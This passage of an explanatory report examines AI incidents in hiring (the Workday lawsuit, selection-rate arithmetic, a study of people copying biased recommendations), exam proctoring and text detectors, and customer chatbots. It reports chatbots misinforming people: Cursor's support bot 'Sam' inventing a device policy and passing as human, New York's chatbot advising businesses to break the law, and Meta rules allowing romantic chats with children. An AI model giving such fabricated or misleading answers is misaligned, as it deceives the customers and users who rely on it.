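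In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group, called a collective, for the age claim, so that other applicants aged 40 or over could be told of the case and join it. The plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" to certify the collective, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also let claims under California law go ahead. Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover applicants outside California seeking jobs outside the state, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). By September the plaintiffs were asking for class actions as well.

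Workday answered on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It opposes the classes, which it says would take in millions of applicants, and wants the court to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Its main arguments are these:

- Workday "made none of the decisions" at issue, because recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject.
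- The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is "no evidence" that the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
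- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument resembles a counterfactual test because it compares employers that use the software with employers that don't. It would be persuasive if similar applicants had succeeded equally often at both kinds of employer. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a handful of people could get the same results everywhere even if the software halved their chances. The argument that many plaintiffs were never scored is more serious, because the scores, even if biased, did not harm applicants who never received one.

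Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. That delay is a good reason for incident databases to record alleged harm without waiting for a verdict. The case also shows a limit of defining incidents by outcome. Nobody disputes that the plaintiffs failed to get the jobs, but an editor still has to decide whether an AI system had anything to do with it, which the parties dispute.

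### Accurate and unequal

A claim of disparate impact usually starts with selection rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a résumé screen passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women:

- Men's selection rate: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%
- Women's selection rate: 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18%
- Impact ratio: 18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths guideline, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The screen would have had to pass 240 women to reach 0.8. Luck is not a plausible explanation for this gap, because if men and women were equally likely to pass, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million times. With few applicants, though, a low ratio could easily be due to chance. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman passing would bring it to 1.

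The screen can still have high accuracy. Suppose 300 of the men and 300 of the women could do the job well, and the screen passes all of those men, 180 of those women, and nobody else. It makes 120 mistakes on 2,000 applicants, so its makers can advertise 94% accuracy. But the 120 people it wrongly rejected are all women, and they make up 40% of the women who could do the job well.

The screen's measured accuracy may be even higher if its makers compare its choices with past decisions. If the old recruiters would have picked the same 480 people, the screen would score 100%, but the ratio would still be 0.6. Further training on the same decisions would not improve the ratio, because the model already copies them perfectly.

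However, a low ratio does not prove that a screen is biased. If only 180 of the women could do the job, a screen that passed exactly those women and the 300 able men would make no mistakes and still have a ratio of 0.6. In US courts, a plaintiff first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

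### The guideline's legal standing

The four-fifths guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for enforcement, and falling below it does not by itself break the law. The legal idea behind it was already present in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". American law has therefore had something like an outcome-based definition of discrimination for more than fifty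 years.

The federal government is now trying to narrow disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) In the office's view, unequal results should matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose, and employers need show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office argues that almost any job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will start choosing people by race or sex. In the worked example, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 could do this by passing 60 more women because they are women, which would raise the ratio to 0.8. The employer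 could also look for a better measure of ability, which the third stage of the courts' test is meant to encourage.

The opinion does not change the law by itself. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact and that defendants will probably use the opinion's arguments in court. The EEOC, which had backed Mobley's theory about agents, has decided to stop investigating disparate-impact cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

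The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The guideline still seems to be in force in early December 2026, but the agency most closely associated with it no longer wants to apply it. Its arithmetic is still useful for checking whom a screen excludes.

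### When a person makes the final choice

Most employers could also make Workday's first argument, that recruiters make the decisions. In one survey, about 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested whether such review corrects for racially biased recommendations.

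The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online survey platform and got usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and was included to disguise the purpose of the study and identify participants who weren't paying attention. Since participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

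Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They took the moderate bias rates from tests of three real language models, and reversed the direction of the bias for some participants. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The table shows the results for the better-paid half of the jobs. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

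| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its own. When the bias was severe, they resisted it only slightly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

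Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status, chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents the test as a possible remedy for companies. The evidence is thin because the test's overall effect was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was.

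The study's design probably makes people look more compliant than recruiters would be. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's advice to break a tie. Participants also had no stake in the result, and most had little or no hiring experience. A recruiter who will work with the new employee might object when the software prefers someone clearly worse. But real recruiters often choose between applicants who look about equally good, and a bias that only breaks ties can still exclude many people.

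Participants also could not easily have seen the bias. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group. A fair tool that picked two of the four at random would also pick both from one group a third of the time. A recruiter who sees one such shortlist therefore has little reason to suspect bias, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone adds up the results of many shortlists.

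The statement "a human makes the final decision" can therefore be true of every rejection even when the software largely determines which groups get interviews. The experiment weakens the inference that a vendor cannot have influenced the result because a recruiter made the choice, but it is not evidence that Workday's features are biased or that any employer's recruiters deferred to them. The experiment also suggests that an employer needs one person to read applications and another to compare selection rates, because the person reading applications can't compare those rates from a single shortlist.

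### Whether biased output is a technical defect

The two counterfactual questions, whether a fault-free system or a different reasonable decision would have prevented the harm, give different answers for these cases.

| Case | Would a fault-free system have prevented the harm? | Would a different decision have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup, as alleged | No, since the software applied the age limits correctly | Yes, if the company had not set them |
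| Amazon's résumé model | Only if its specification required it to treat equally able men and women alike | Yes, if the company tested for bias before anyone relied on it |
| Workday, as alleged | Unknown, since nobody has established what the features did to most of the plaintiffs | Unknown; if the claims are right, comparing selection rates might have revealed the problem |
| The Washington experiment | Yes, if "fault-free" includes neutral recommendations | Yes in principle, but participants seldom resisted the bias |

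Many engineers would object to the "only if" in Amazon's row. They would say that a model that marks women down for being women is defective whatever its specification includes, just as a bridge that collapses in the wind is defective even if its designers left wind out of the specification. Avižienis and colleagues' idea of a specification fault supports this view. So does the Washington experiment, in which people chose evenly when the recommendations were even, so fixing the model would have fixed the outcome. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) argues for correcting bias in the systems themselves, in addition to any human intervention, because earlier research found that even experienced and sceptical recruiters sometimes deferred to an AI's inconsistent advice. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the Washington study, also does not want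 to put all the responsibility on users, because the scientists who build these systems know the risks.

This is a strong argument about where to make repairs, and it is probably right for Amazon's model. It is less helpful for deciding what counts as a defect, because "biased" has more than one meaning. In the version of the worked example where 300 men and 180 women could do the job, a screen that makes no mistakes passes men and women at unequal rates. To bring the women's pass rate to 0.8 of the men's, it would have to pass 60 women who can't do the job or reject 75 men who can. An engineer could build a screen that makes no mistakes or one that reaches the 0.8 ratio, but not one that does both, and testing the software can't show which standard the employer should choose.

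It is better to decide before launch whether a hiring tool's specification should cover bias. If an employer specifies that equally able men and women must pass at similar rates, a screen that rejects 40% of the able women fails its tests, and the developer has an ordinary fault to fix. If the specification covers only accuracy, the same screen passes with a score of 94%. The same 120 women lose their interviews in both cases, but the bias counts as a technical fault only in the first.

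## Exam proctoring and the human check on automated suspicion

Unlike most applicants rejected by a biased screen, students flagged by exam software usually learn why, because someone at the university has to make the accusation. Universities that use such software generally promise that a person will check the flag before anyone makes an accusation, so an honest student depends heavily on what that check involves.

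### How remote proctoring works

Remote proctoring software monitors students who take an exam at home, and many universities adopted it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Products differ, but a typical session goes like this:

1. The student shows their face, and often an identity card, to the webcam. Some products also make the student film the room.
2. An algorithm checks that the webcam image contains a face. This is face detection, which is simpler than face recognition, where software compares the face with a stored picture.
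3. During the exam, the software records the student and marks anything on a list of suspicious signs, such as a second voice, movement in the room or a gaze that keeps leaving the screen.
4. A person reviews the marked moments and decides whether to accuse the student.

Proctorio, a widely used proctoring product, can see which websites students visit and which files they download, according to Ad Valvas' *Students exposed to cybercriminals during online exams*. The company emphasises that its system only flags behaviour and that exam administrators decide what to do about it. Workday similarly says that recruiters make the decisions when they use its software.

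A flag can be accurate and still mislead. If a student stares at the ceiling while thinking, a gaze tracker that reports this is correct about where the student looked, but the student hasn't cheated.

The software can also cause trouble before anyone reviews a flag. In 2021 Amaya Ross, a Black student at a college in Ohio, spent 45 minutes trying to get into a 30-minute quiz, changing the lighting, background and her position because a proctoring program couldn't detect her face. The AI Incident Database's *Universities* page records that she finally got in by pointing an LED flashlight at herself.

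### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 students take an exam and 2% of them cheat. The software flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest students:

- Cheats flagged: 90% of 200 = 180
- Honest students flagged: 5% of 9,800 = 490
- Share of flags that are right: 180 ÷ 670 = about 27%

If the university accused everyone the software flagged, 73% of the accusations would be false. The false flags outnumber the correct ones because there are 49 honest students for every cheat. The software has still classified 9,490 of the 10,000 students correctly, so its makers can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. People easily confuse the share of honest students who get flagged, which is 5%, with the share of flagged students who are honest, which is 73%.

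If *c* is the share of students who cheat, *d* the share of cheaters flagged and *f* the share of honest students flagged, the share of flagged students who cheated is *cd* ÷ (*cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*). The table shows how much that share depends on *c*, which the software's makers don't control.

| Students who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
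| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

These rates are invented, and 90% may be too high. *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* mentions a 2021 study in which Proctorio caught none of the students the researchers had told to cheat.

### The English tests in Britain

The best-documented case of automated suspicion in exams is the voice check of TOEIC, an English test run by the American organisation ETS. From 2011, most foreign students needed to pass TOEIC or another approved English test to get a British visa. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators reading out answers to other parts. At the Home Office's request, ETS ran voice recognition software over its old recordings to look for the same voice under several names.

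The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%, including some taken abroad. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58% of the matches and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS also reclassified some tests after looking at the pattern of results at each test centre. It finally declared 58% of the British tests "invalid" and 39% "questionable", and cleared only 2,222.

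Hoffmann, who uses the case as an example of failed human oversight, writes that the software flagged 97% of the recordings, but according to the National Audit Office's figures, that is the share of British tests that were invalid or questionable after the human review. Hoffmann suspects that the listeners deferred to the software, but they doubted 42% of its matches, so they weren't simply approving them. Their doubts did little to help the candidates, because most of the doubtful matches ended up as "questionable", and a candidate with that result had to retake a test and attend an interview to extend a visa.

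The listeners also had a heavy workload. ETS started with 19 experienced staff and added about 70 more. If every match was checked twice, each listener would have done about 1,300 checks on average. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, and it ran no pilot and had no control group, so nobody measured how often listeners confirmed a false match.

Five civil servants visited ETS in 2014 and heard a small number of recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results and didn't get an expert opinion on the method until 2016. The House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts' *English language tests for overseas students* (2019) concluded that the Home Office had "rushed to penalise students" without establishing whether its evidence was reliable. By March 2019, at least 2,468 people with a TOEIC flag on their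 record had been through enforced removal and 7,206 had left voluntarily, though some may have gone for other reasons.

Accused students found it hard to answer the charge. Many had no direct right of appeal, and ETS didn't release recordings at first. One student told the auditors that the Home Office's letter placed his test in Leicester, but that he had bank records showing he was in London that day. Officials replied that this didn't prove his innocence, since he could have used a stand-in.

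### How good the voice evidence was

Two experts gave very different estimates of how many people ETS had wrongly identified. One, working for the National Union of Students in 2015, estimated up to 2,000. This figure seems to come from multiplying a software error rate of up to 20% by a human error rate of up to 30%, which gives 6% of the invalid tests. The multiplication is valid only if the human listeners' errors were independent of the software's. In 2016, the Home Office's expert started from a 2% error rate in a pilot of a different ETS test and estimated that well under 1% of the identifications were wrong, or fewer than about 350 people. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and neither could listen to many of the recordings.

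The courts became more confident in the Home Office's evidence over time. The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) traces the rulings. In 2016 an immigration tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the evidence and thought it only just enough to require an explanation from the accused. In 2022 the same tribunal, with more evidence, called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" and saw no proper basis for putting its false positive rate above 3%. A 2024 ruling reached the same conclusion, and the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026) guidance for caseworkers describes both decisions.

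Part of the tribunal's 2022 reasoning was a base-rate argument. The tribunal held that fraud at the test centres was so widespread that an accusation against any one candidate was more plausible from the start, although this alone could never prove a case. The argument is sound, as the last row of the table shows, but widespread fraud also makes a false match more convincing when an honest candidate used a corrupt centre. Even if only 3% of the British results classed as invalid were wrong, about 1,000 tests would have been misclassified.

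A voice match can be correct even if the recording is linked to the wrong candidate. Computer experts suggested that a corrupt test centre might have attached a stand-in's recording to an honest candidate's name. The tribunal dismissed this as a theoretical possibility unsupported by detailed evidence.

Accused people won about 40% of their first appeals, but many won on human rights grounds, such as family life in Britain, so that figure doesn't show how often the accusations were wrong. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of them the person proved their innocence, and in another 57% the Home Office failed to prove cheating.

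In June 2026 the High Court ruled that the Home Office may not accuse Naveed Khan and Ashiqur Rahman of fraud again when it defends their claims for damages, because both had won their appeals and the Home Office had not challenged those decisions. It may still accuse Mosaraf Hossain. The day before his hearing in 2019, the Home Office gave him permission to stay, which ended the tribunal's power to hear his case. He turned up anyway, hoping to clear his name. The judge didn't decide whether he had cheated, and noted evidence on both sides.

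The evidence therefore does not fully support Hoffmann's description of the voice software as "flawed". Organised cheating did take place, and courts convicted 25 people for their part in it. The Home Office's conduct is easier to judge, because it acted against thousands of people for two years before asking an independent expert how often the method might be wrong. That was a failure of governance even if the software turns out to have been very accurate.

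### Robin Pocornie and VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student at VU Amsterdam, took exams through the proctoring software Proctorio in 2020–21. She often got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times the software shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again. She suspected that it worked badly on dark skin. The university denied this, and she complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination cases.

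In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim ruling in a case between a student and VU over proctoring software. The Institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains that two facts were enough to create a presumption of discrimination. Both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced her, and research showed that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. She could rely on this general evidence because she had no effective way to examine the software. VU had ten weeks to produce better evidence. The supplier had cited an outside study but kept it secret, and VU's own data didn't compare her adequately with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) notes that the Institute's decisions aren't binding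 and that it can't impose fines.

In its final ruling in October 2023, the Institute found that VU had not discriminated against her through the software. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that VU had shown other causes for her login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute didn't blame VU for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand, since the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. However, VU had waited seven months to deal with her complaint, a delay the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. VU apologised. Proctorio then ended its contract with the university over the handling of the complaint, as it announced in *Our commitment to our principles*.

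The two rulings are compatible because the interim one decided who had to produce evidence, while the final one decided what the evidence showed about one student. Neither established whether Proctorio works equally well on all skin colours. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticises the Institute for looking at Pocornie's case in isolation. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had also argued that VU's statistics, written up by a VU professor, didn't prove the software fair. But the Institute could have accepted that the software was generally worse on dark skin and still concluded that glasses and a bad connection explained Pocornie's problems.

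A face detector that fails when someone wears glasses also performs poorly. The interruptions happened under either explanation, so a register based on harm could have listed them in 2021 and kept the entry after the final ruling, changing only the explanation. An editor would still have to decide whether the interrupted exams were more than an inconvenience.

In both countries, general evidence changed who had to explain what had happened. In Amsterdam, it was the university, which had the login data. In Britain, the Home Office still formally had to prove dishonesty, but in practice the student had to account for a recording that ETS held.

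### When the suspicion is about an essay

Many universities also use software that estimates whether a language model wrote a student's text. These detectors commonly measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. They can also flag people who write in plain, conventional English, including many who learned it as a second language. A 2024 entry in the AI Incident Database names three students, Moira Olmsted, Ken Sahib and Marley Stevens, who were reportedly penalized for work they had written themselves.

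Students submit far more essays than exams, which gives a detector many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. If a student's writing style causes the errors, they aren't independent, and the detector flags the same few students repeatedly. A lecturer may then take the third flag as confirmation of the first two, even though all three come from the same mistake.

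In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce reportedly told final-year students that he had pasted their assignments into ChatGPT, rather than a detector, and asked whether it had written them. He said he would give a zero or a temporary "incomplete" if the answer was yes. ChatGPT has no record of what it has written for other people, and it produces plausible answers whether or not they are true. If it answers yes equally often for honest essays and essays written by ChatGPT, a student with a 2% chance of having cheated before the check still has a 2% chance after a yes.

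This was a failure of judgement, since the instructor would have found the problem if he had spent a few minutes testing an essay of his own. The AI Incident Database's automatic labels for *Incident 538* give a person as the main cause but classify the case under "lack of capability or robustness". The university later said that nobody had failed or been barred from graduating because of the issue, though students described panic about their diplomas.

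### Why people go along with the flag

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a false flag, or to miss cheating because the software didn't flag it. The bias arises partly because checking a machine that is usually right feels like wasted work. Anchoring adds to it, since a reviewer who opens a clip already marked "suspicious" may see a furtive glance where another viewer would see someone thinking.

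As with recruiters who follow biased hiring advice, the pattern is visible only across many decisions. Even then, the rate at which reviewers agree with the software means little by itself. A perfect reviewer would reject 73% of the flags in the worked example, but only 5% at a test centre where half the candidates cheat. We can't tell whether ETS's listeners were right to doubt 42% of the matches unless we know how many were false.

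Institutions can reduce a review to a formality even when the reviewer is careful. A university that buys software to save staff time won't want staff to spend that time checking flags. A reviewer who clears a student who cheated may have to answer for it, while a false accusation mainly harms the student. A reviewer who rejects three out of four flags will look obstructive to a manager who believes the software is 95% accurate. The Home Office was also under pressure in 2014, because it had longstanding concerns about student visas and a television programme had just exposed the fraud. The Committee of Public Accounts later recommended that the Home Office's leaders promote "a culture of curiosity".

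### Whether better detection would be enough

A better face detector would have spared Ross her 45 minutes, and cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would flag 392 fewer honest students in the worked example. But for 95% of flags to be right when only 2% of students cheat, software that catches 95% of cheats would have to flag no more than about one honest student in 1,000.

Even if detection were perfect, a person would still have to judge whether anyone had done something wrong. A perfect gaze tracker wouldn't show why a student looked away, and a perfect voice matcher wouldn't show how a recording came to be filed under somebody's name. If a detector could prove that a language model had written a paragraph, the lecturer would still need to know whether the course allowed it.

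A reviewer therefore needs evidence independent of the flag, such as drafts of an essay or a conversation about the answers. Suppose this second check leads to accusations against 80% of the flagged cheats and 5% of the flagged honest students. The accused would be 144 cheats and about 25 honest students, so 85% of the accusations would be right, up from 27%. Watching the same clip again wouldn't achieve this, because whatever triggered a false flag might also mislead the reviewer.

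At 15 minutes each, reviewing 670 flags takes one person about 168 hours, more than four weeks of work. A university that allows that person two working days has in effect decided to give each student less than a minute and a half.

The reviewer must be able to dismiss a flag without leaving the student under a lesser suspicion, and managers shouldn't treat a high dismissal rate as a fault. They could test the review by mixing in recordings that the software did not flag, without telling the reviewers which ones. If reviewers find cheating as often in those as in the flagged recordings, either the flags don't pick out cheating or the reviewers can't recognize it. ETS could have run a similar test with recordings of people whose identity it had verified.

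In the example, about 25 honest students would still face an accusation after the second check. They need to see the evidence and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. The appeal has to come before the penalty takes effect, because winning years later does much less for someone who has already lost a course and left the country.

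## Customer chatbots and the company's responsibility for what they say

Usually nobody checks a customer chatbot's answers before customers read them, whereas a university can have staff review its proctoring software's flags before they affect a student. If a chatbot's answer is false, the company may blame a fault in the model, but the customer may reply that the company chose to use the model to answer on its behalf.

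### Why language models make things up

A language model can give a false answer, usually called a hallucination, in the same fluent, confident wording as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking a leading model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

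Part of the cause is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text which strings of words are likely. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays don't, so a model that has rarely or never seen somebody's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues prove that models will make such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of sorting answers into valid and invalid ones:

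error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid answers, |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the last two terms are small. If the text gives no clue to the dates, sorting is no better than chance, with an error rate of one half, and the model will get nearly all of them wrong. By a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

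Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting doubt. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.4 and admitting doubt would be better. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences also rewards confident guessing.

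Researchers disagree about how far chatbot hallucination can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, which would make the practical target "management and disclosure, not elimination". But it also cites evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The proof matters less for an airline's chatbot, which doesn't have to answer every question. An airline willing to pay for the staff can limit the chatbot's topics and have employees answer the rest.

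Whether a chatbot's fabricated answer is a technical fault depends on the system's specification, as it does for a biased hiring screen. Either way, the makers of chatbot models have published the fact that the models can give false answers, so a company that deploys one can hardly call such answers unforeseeable.

### The airline and the bereavement fare

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on the airline's site with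 the correct policy, which did not apply once travel was complete.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and did not pay.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

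The legal wrong was negligent misrepresentation. To prove it, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers accepted all of this and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers's arithmetic seems to contain two $10 slips, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced fare to Toronto. Both reduced the award, so the damages should apparently have been $670.88.)

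### No finding of a technical defect

Moffatt did not have to prove a technical defect, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers made no finding that the chatbot had fabricated a refund policy, though lawyers sometimes describe *Moffatt* as a ruling about a hallucination. The title of the law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, for example, calls the policy "fabricated".

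Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots gave answers that employees had written in advance. If Air Canada's did, somebody at the airline had probably described the policy wrongly or failed to update the text, and the chatbot repeated the error. The result would have been the same, because Rivers based it on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. The step was even smaller if this chatbot was also pre-programmed.

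The decision has little authority beyond its own facts. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court. In an email to other academic lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) thought that the decision analysed the problem "rather superficially". That criticism is fair on negligence. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it, without evidence of how anyone had tested the chatbot. A company with thorough test records might still argue that a rare false answer was not negligent.

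A more accurate chatbot would have prevented Moffatt's loss. An employee could also have prevented it by comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to, which might have taken five minutes. After the mistake, Air Canada could still have honoured the answer.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams. The city promised "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published their tests of it. As The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts, the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. It also got the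 minimum wage wrong.

In its answer about tips, the chatbot cited relevant guidance from the city but then drew a conclusion that was "laughably wrong", according to Wilkins, a writer for the website Futurism. A model can still give a wrong answer when it has the right documents.

Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Adams conceded the answers were "wrong in some areas". He kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers, seems to have restricted the questions it would take, and added warnings. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called this "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said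 cutting it could save about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

A model that knew the law and applied it correctly would have solved the problem. Without one, officials could have asked a city lawyer in 2023 to write 50 questions with known answers, and delayed the launch until the chatbot passed. By the end of March 2024, reporters had given officials a list of unlawful answers, so keeping the chatbot open to the public meant accepting that it would produce more. It is unclear how many business owners followed the advice, so the case is a stronger example of bad governance than of proven harm.

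The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had poorly managed MyCity, the wider project that included the chatbot. This fits the view that AI incidents are not only technical failures, although the finding covers the project and its contracts as a whole.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Fortune reports that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. One such email, quoted by eWeek, said that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Some users cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly corrected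 the answer.

According to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), Truell explained that the logouts were an accidental result of a change meant to make sessions more secure. Customers first ran into a software bug and then received a fabricated explanation that made it look deliberate. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* page lists the invented policy as the incident. That seems right, since few people cancel a subscription over a bug that the company has promised to fix.

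A better model would have avoided the false explanation, but it might not have found the cause of the problem. If nobody at Cursor had yet diagnosed the bug, the best available answer was "I don't know, and I'm passing this to a colleague", the kind of answer that benchmarks discourage. Cursor could have required this answer by sending any problem without a documented explanation to a person. It could also have told customers that Sam was software. Afterwards it refunded the user who complained and began labelling AI replies. Unlike Air Canada, it never disputed that it was responsible for what its chatbot said.

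### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. Staff and contractors used it when building and training the chatbots. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) quotes a rule that let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another passage allowed a chatbot to recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

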